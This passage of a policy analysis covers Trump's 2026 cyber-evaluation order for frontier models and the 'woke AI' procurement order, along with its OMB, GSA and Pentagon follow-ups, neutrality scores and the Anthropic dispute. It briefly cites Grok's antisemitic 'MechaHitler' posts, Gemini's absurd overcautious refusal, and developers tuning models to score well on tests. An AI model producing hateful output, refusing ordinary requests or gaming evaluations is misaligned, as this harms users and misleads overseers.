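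Trump called off the signing of the draft order hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks, the "former AI czar", raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump said he didn't like "certain aspects" of the draft (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a weaker version on 2 June.

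That version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is Executive Order 14409. It gives agencies 60 days to set up a process with three main steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
2. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
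3. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

All of this is voluntary for the companies. The order adds that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

Sacks defended it on X the same day. *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), from NewsBusters, a conservative site that criticizes the mainstream press, quotes his post. He acknowledged the worry that the arrangement "could morph into an 'FDA for AI'", an agency that would have to approve models before release, as the FDA does with new drugs. He said the order "expressly forbids" this. He also said that officials had agreed to apply it only to models with a big jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not to routine updates. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for review. Sacks called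 the cut to 30 a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

On X, the White House science office called a New York Times report on the order "lazy and inaccurate" and denied that the government was "conducting oversight of all new models".

The order supports Zvi's side, since it suggests that an administration committed to the race could still ask to see a dangerous model early. In 2025 Transformer had feared that the plan's safety promises might be little more than lip service, and the order went further than that. But Mythos seems to have prompted the order, and officials might well have responded much the same way if the plan had never mentioned evaluations. The order doesn't name CAISI. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge, and CAISI's parent body is only one of those they must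 consult.

Habryka could point to how the order changed before Trump signed it. NewsBusters reports that Trump had worried about regulation slowing American companies in their race with China, which is close to the mechanism Habryka described. Concern about the race limited how much caution the White House would accept. The order also covers only models that are unusually good at hacking, so it would not cover a model that its developers had trouble controlling but that had only ordinary hacking ability.

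## The dispute over the "woke AI" order

The anger behind the "woke AI" order goes back to February 2024, when Google released an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures. One user asked for America's Founding Fathers and got portraits of Black, Asian and Native American men. Google took the product down and fixed it, but David Sacks and other venture capitalists kept complaining about "woke" AI on podcasts and social media for more than a year, according to an Associated Press report in The Star, *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*.

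Marc Andreessen said on a podcast in December 2024 that the pictures were "100% intentional". He described "squads" of employees who write policies and build them into the models. Google said that image models tend to favor lighter-skinned people unless developers adjust them, and that its correction had gone too far. Google did adjust the model on purpose, as Andreessen said, but the absurd results look more like a botched correction than a goal.

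Elon Musk's influence shows in the order's vocabulary. He often describes the mission of Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, as "truth-seeking", and the order uses the same term for the first of its two principles.

### How the order defines the problem

In its opening section, the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "an existential threat to reliable AI". It counts four things as DEI in an AI model:

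- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex
- manipulating how the model's outputs represent race or sex
- incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism
- discriminating by race or sex

Almost everyone would call the first of these a fault. The item about concepts is much broader, because a model might "incorporate" critical race theory just by explaining it accurately when asked.

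The order gives three examples of bad behavior without naming a company. Gizmodo's *Can 'MechaHitler' Pass Trump's Anti-Woke AI Test?* traced them to Google's Gemini. In one example, a model wouldn't "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Users had been asking Gemini whether it would misgender Caitlyn Jenner to prevent one. The other two examples are about pictures, but the order's main rule applies to large language models, which it defines as models that produce text, so an image generator sold on its own would fall outside the rule.

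Sacks wrote on X that when people asked him how to define "woke", he told them "there's only one person to call: Chris Rufo". Rufo answered that he had also helped "identify DEI ideologies within the operating constitutions of these systems", presumably meaning the written principles that developers give their models. In a post that Zvi reproduces, Rufo described his input as minor. Neither man said which words in the order were Rufo's.

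The action plan also recommends removing references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from federal guidance on AI risks. Zvi approved of removing that language and leaving the guidance neutral. He was more worried by the plan's demand for "objective" models, which he thought risked repeating what Biden had done "only in reverse". Removing the references to misinformation is also somewhat inconsistent with an order about truthfulness, since officials who want truthful models have good reason to care about misinformation.

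### What a vendor has to do

The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its responses in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

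That last exception lets vendors comply fairly easily by disclosing a model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before the user types anything), specifications, test results or other relevant documents. The order tells officials to avoid, where practicable, demanding model weights.

The rest of the order sets up a sequence:

1. OMB had 120 days, until 20 November 2025, to issue guidance. The guidance had to allow for technical limitations, leave vendors room to take different approaches and make appropriate exceptions for national security systems.
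2. Agencies then had 90 days to adopt procedures for checking the models they buy.
3. New contracts must require compliance with both principles. Agencies must also add these terms to existing contracts where practicable.
4. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

Zvi read the disclosure clause and asked, "So that's it then, at least as written?" He expected no change in what agencies bought.

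### Moran's question about gender identity

Nick Moran raised a harder case with Mackenzie Arnold, of the legal think tank LawAI, in an exchange that Zvi reproduces without naming the platform. Moran pointed out that the order's opening section treats "transgenderism" as part of DEI, and asked what "truthful" would then mean when someone asks a model about the concept.

Suppose an employee of a federal health agency asks a model the agency has bought what gender identity is. The truth-seeking principle applies because the question seeks factual information. Much of the answer is easy to check, such as what the term means, how doctors use it and what a particular law says about it. Where the medical evidence is incomplete, the model should say so. If the employee then asks whether a trans woman is a woman, the answer depends partly on what people mean by "woman", so facts alone won't settle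 it.

The neutrality principle matters more for the follow-up question. A developer that instructed the model always to give one answer would violate the principle if it kept the instruction secret, but would apparently comply if it disclosed the instruction, whichever answer it had chosen. The model could also argue for one side if the employee asked it to.

If officials use the order's opening section to interpret "truthful", they could decide that a model is repeating an ideology, and therefore isn't truthful, whenever it treats gender identity as a meaningful concept. Disclosure wouldn't clearly protect the developer, because the order accepts it as a way to comply only with the neutrality principle.

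Arnold disagreed with the opening section but thought that stretching truthfulness this far would be "a major overreach". Arnold wanted OMB to make clear that truthfulness was a narrower concept. Arnold thought this was compatible with the order, but conceded some risk that officials would use the word broadly. OMB's later guidance repeated the principle without defining "truthful".

### A light touch, or pressure to self-censor

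Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the order was "pretty light touch". In his view, it doesn't prohibit an ideological agenda and only requires developers to disclose any deliberate steering. Jim Secreto, a former official in Biden's Commerce Department, said companies that want federal contracts would feel "strong pressure" to censor themselves, even if no official told them what to remove.

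Secreto compared the order to China's use of state power against disfavored views. He acknowledged that the methods differ, since Chinese regulators audit and approve models before release and require companies to filter out subjects such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown. Chilson rejected the comparison and said that nothing in the order required or banned "certain types of output". He was right that the order doesn't list forbidden topics. But it does require truthful output, and an official could use that requirement to object to an answer, as the Moran example shows.

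Self-censorship is hard to observe from outside because a company that softens its model's answers has no reason to announce it. The companies' public reactions don't show whether the order led to self-censorship either. Microsoft declined to comment to the Associated Press, and Anthropic, Google and Meta didn't immediately respond. OpenAI said it was waiting for detailed guidance but believed its work on making ChatGPT objective already met the requirements.

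Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued that the order was unconstitutional. On launch day, he wrote to the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, urging them to fight it. His letters, quoted in *Markey says Trump's AI Action Plan and Executive Order are "factually baseless and patently unconstitutional"* (Office of Senator Markey, 2025), described a "vague definition of ideological neutrality" backed by contracts worth millions or billions of dollars. He considered this interference with private speech that the First Amendment forbids.

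The order applies only to federal purchases, which partly answers Markey and which Zvi called a promising sign. How well this limit protects other users depends on how companies respond. A developer could build a separate version for federal employees and leave its public model alone, but if it sells the same model to everyone, any change it makes to please an agency will reach all its customers.

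### Models that lean left without steering

Zvi questioned the idea of neutrality itself. He said almost every AI model leans center-left and modestly libertarian in most situations because developers train them all on the same internet and the same "base reality". He argued that if the White House bans developers from deliberately biasing their models, the models will still lean this way. He offered no measurements to support the claim, and the phrase "base reality" implies that some of the lean is accurate, which many conservatives would dispute.

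The argument still points to a conflict between two meanings of neutrality in the order. If neutrality means that developers don't steer a model's politics, a model with an accidental political lean can comply. If it means politically balanced answers, developers may have to steer the model deliberately, and someone has to decide what counts as balanced. The order's ban on "intentionally" encoded judgments suggests the first meaning, while its demand for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" could support either.

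Google's image generator shows why neither reading is fully satisfying. According to Google, the uncorrected model favored lighter-skinned people, so leaving it alone would also have produced biased pictures. The Associated Press wrote that the order pushes the industry to abandon years of work on this kind of bias. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, of the civil rights coalition The Leadership Conference, told the AP there was "no such thing as woke AI", only AI that discriminates and AI that works for everyone. Gizmodo listed some biases the order doesn't mention, including models attributing negative qualities to people who write in African American Vernacular English.

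### Whether Grok would pass

Grok was an awkward case for an administration that wanted neutral AI. In July 2025 it posted many antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Days later, xAI announced a defense contract worth up to $200 million. When the Associated Press asked about the "woke AI" order, xAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's general praise for the AI announcements but didn't answer a follow-up question about Grok.

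Markey thought there was a double standard. On 1 May 2025 Grok had written that "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right", and Markey said Republicans would have opened an investigation if ChatGPT or Gemini had written the same about the left. Republicans might well have done so, but the quotation is weak evidence of what xAI did, because chatbots can give confident but wrong accounts of their own training.

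Grok's posts would be hard to defend under the order's requirement that models answer factual questions truthfully. Whether they violated ideological neutrality depends on their cause, because the order bans partisan judgments only if a developer built them in intentionally and kept them hidden from users. Posts that resulted from an accident could therefore comply with that ban, however offensive they were.

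Merve Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wrote that her group and other civil society organizations had warned OMB that buying or using Grok violated the order. Hickok (2026), *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, lists claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and Holocaust denial talking points among Grok's outputs. Grok was nevertheless available on GenAI.mil, a Defense Department platform that more than three million people can use. xAI also signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents per agency.

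### From the order to the contracts

The Office of Management and Budget issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04), on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. Trump signed his order against state AI laws the same day. The guidance restates the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI".

The memo divides what agencies ask of vendors into two levels:

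- **Required for every purchase:** an acceptable use policy, documents describing the model or its data, resources for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.
- **Optional, depending on how the agency plans to use the model:** system prompts, details of content filters, the results of bias tests, and any changes the developer made to comply with rules from a government other than the US federal government.

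Chilson and Zvi had emphasized disclosure of the instructions that steer a model, but agencies don't have to ask for them. An agency could therefore meet the requirements without learning how the developer had steered its model on political questions. The memo does suggest that models used by the public may need closer examination.

National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable. The memo required agencies to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026, and it expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

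The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, then proposed a stricter contract clause. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applied to AI contracts generally. According to LexBlog, it let the government test a system for bias and truthfulness at any time without disclosing its methods, and suspend the system or end the contract if the vendor failed to meet the principles. Undisclosed test methods would be especially troubling for a company worried about political pressure, because its contract would depend on the results.

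The industry objected, and GSA published a much milder draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June draft covers only language models that process government data, with exceptions for models inside common products such as word processors. A vendor would have to pay removal costs only if it failed to fix a problem after specific written notice, and the government would have to give the vendor enough information to understand the complaint. The March draft had referred to "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion", but GSA removed the example in June. Comments were due in early August.

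The Pentagon then issued a memo and three templates for buying AI on 20 October 2026, fifteen months after the order. Officials can use them to choose what information to request, tell bidders what to submit and write the principles into contracts. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the memo calls compliance mandatory but lets each part of the department adapt the language to the risk of each purchase.

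### Scores for political neutrality

Some developers had begun to publish evidence of neutrality before agencies could require it. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that its latest Claude model had scored 94% for political "even-handedness" (Roytburg, 2025, *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*). Anthropic designed and ran the test itself, so the score is evidence of what the company was aiming for but can't replace an outside evaluation.

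OMB's memo suggests one way to run such a test, using pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for one essay in favor of gun control and another against it, then check whether the model argues both sides with similar care. This works well for questions of value but less well for questions of fact, because a model that argues equally well that humans are and aren't warming the planet would look even-handed while misleading a reader who wanted to know which was true. A vendor could therefore improve its neutrality score while doing worse on truth-seeking.

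Hickok mainly criticizes the memo for accepting results from the companies that profit from them. An earlier OMB memo required independent evaluation when agencies bought AI, but this one doesn't mention it for language models. She also points out that developers can tune a model to do well on a popular test without improving its behavior in ordinary use.

### "Woke" as a charge against Anthropic

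Kratsios told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government a model that wasn't truth-seeking and accurate were "pretty harsh". Hickok wrote in March 2026 that the administration still hadn't imposed any. No vendor is publicly known to have lost a contract under the "woke AI" order. But agencies disclose little about the terms of these purchases, so a decision not to buy a model could easily go unnoticed.

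Officials did use the word "woke" against Anthropic, but to criticize its lobbying. In October 2025 Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a prominent Democratic donor, praised the company as "one of the good guys". Sacks replied on X that the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California". His post gave no example of a biased answer from Claude. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* connects his criticism to the company's opposition to Trump's tax and spending bill, which had once included the moratorium on state AI laws.

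The dispute became much more serious in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models because of concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump wrote on his platform, Truth Social, that the country would never let "a radical left, woke company" dictate how its military fights, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The Pentagon also labeled the company a supply chain risk.

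This resembled what Secreto and Markey had warned about, with the government using its purchasing power against a company whose views it disliked, though none of it depended on the "woke AI" order. On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic. She permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures, ruling that it had punished protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes her finding that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing it.

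Anthropic lost a separate case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could exclude it under a supply chain security law. The technology trade association CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision left contractors less certain about what could count as a supply chain risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it seemed likely to agree.
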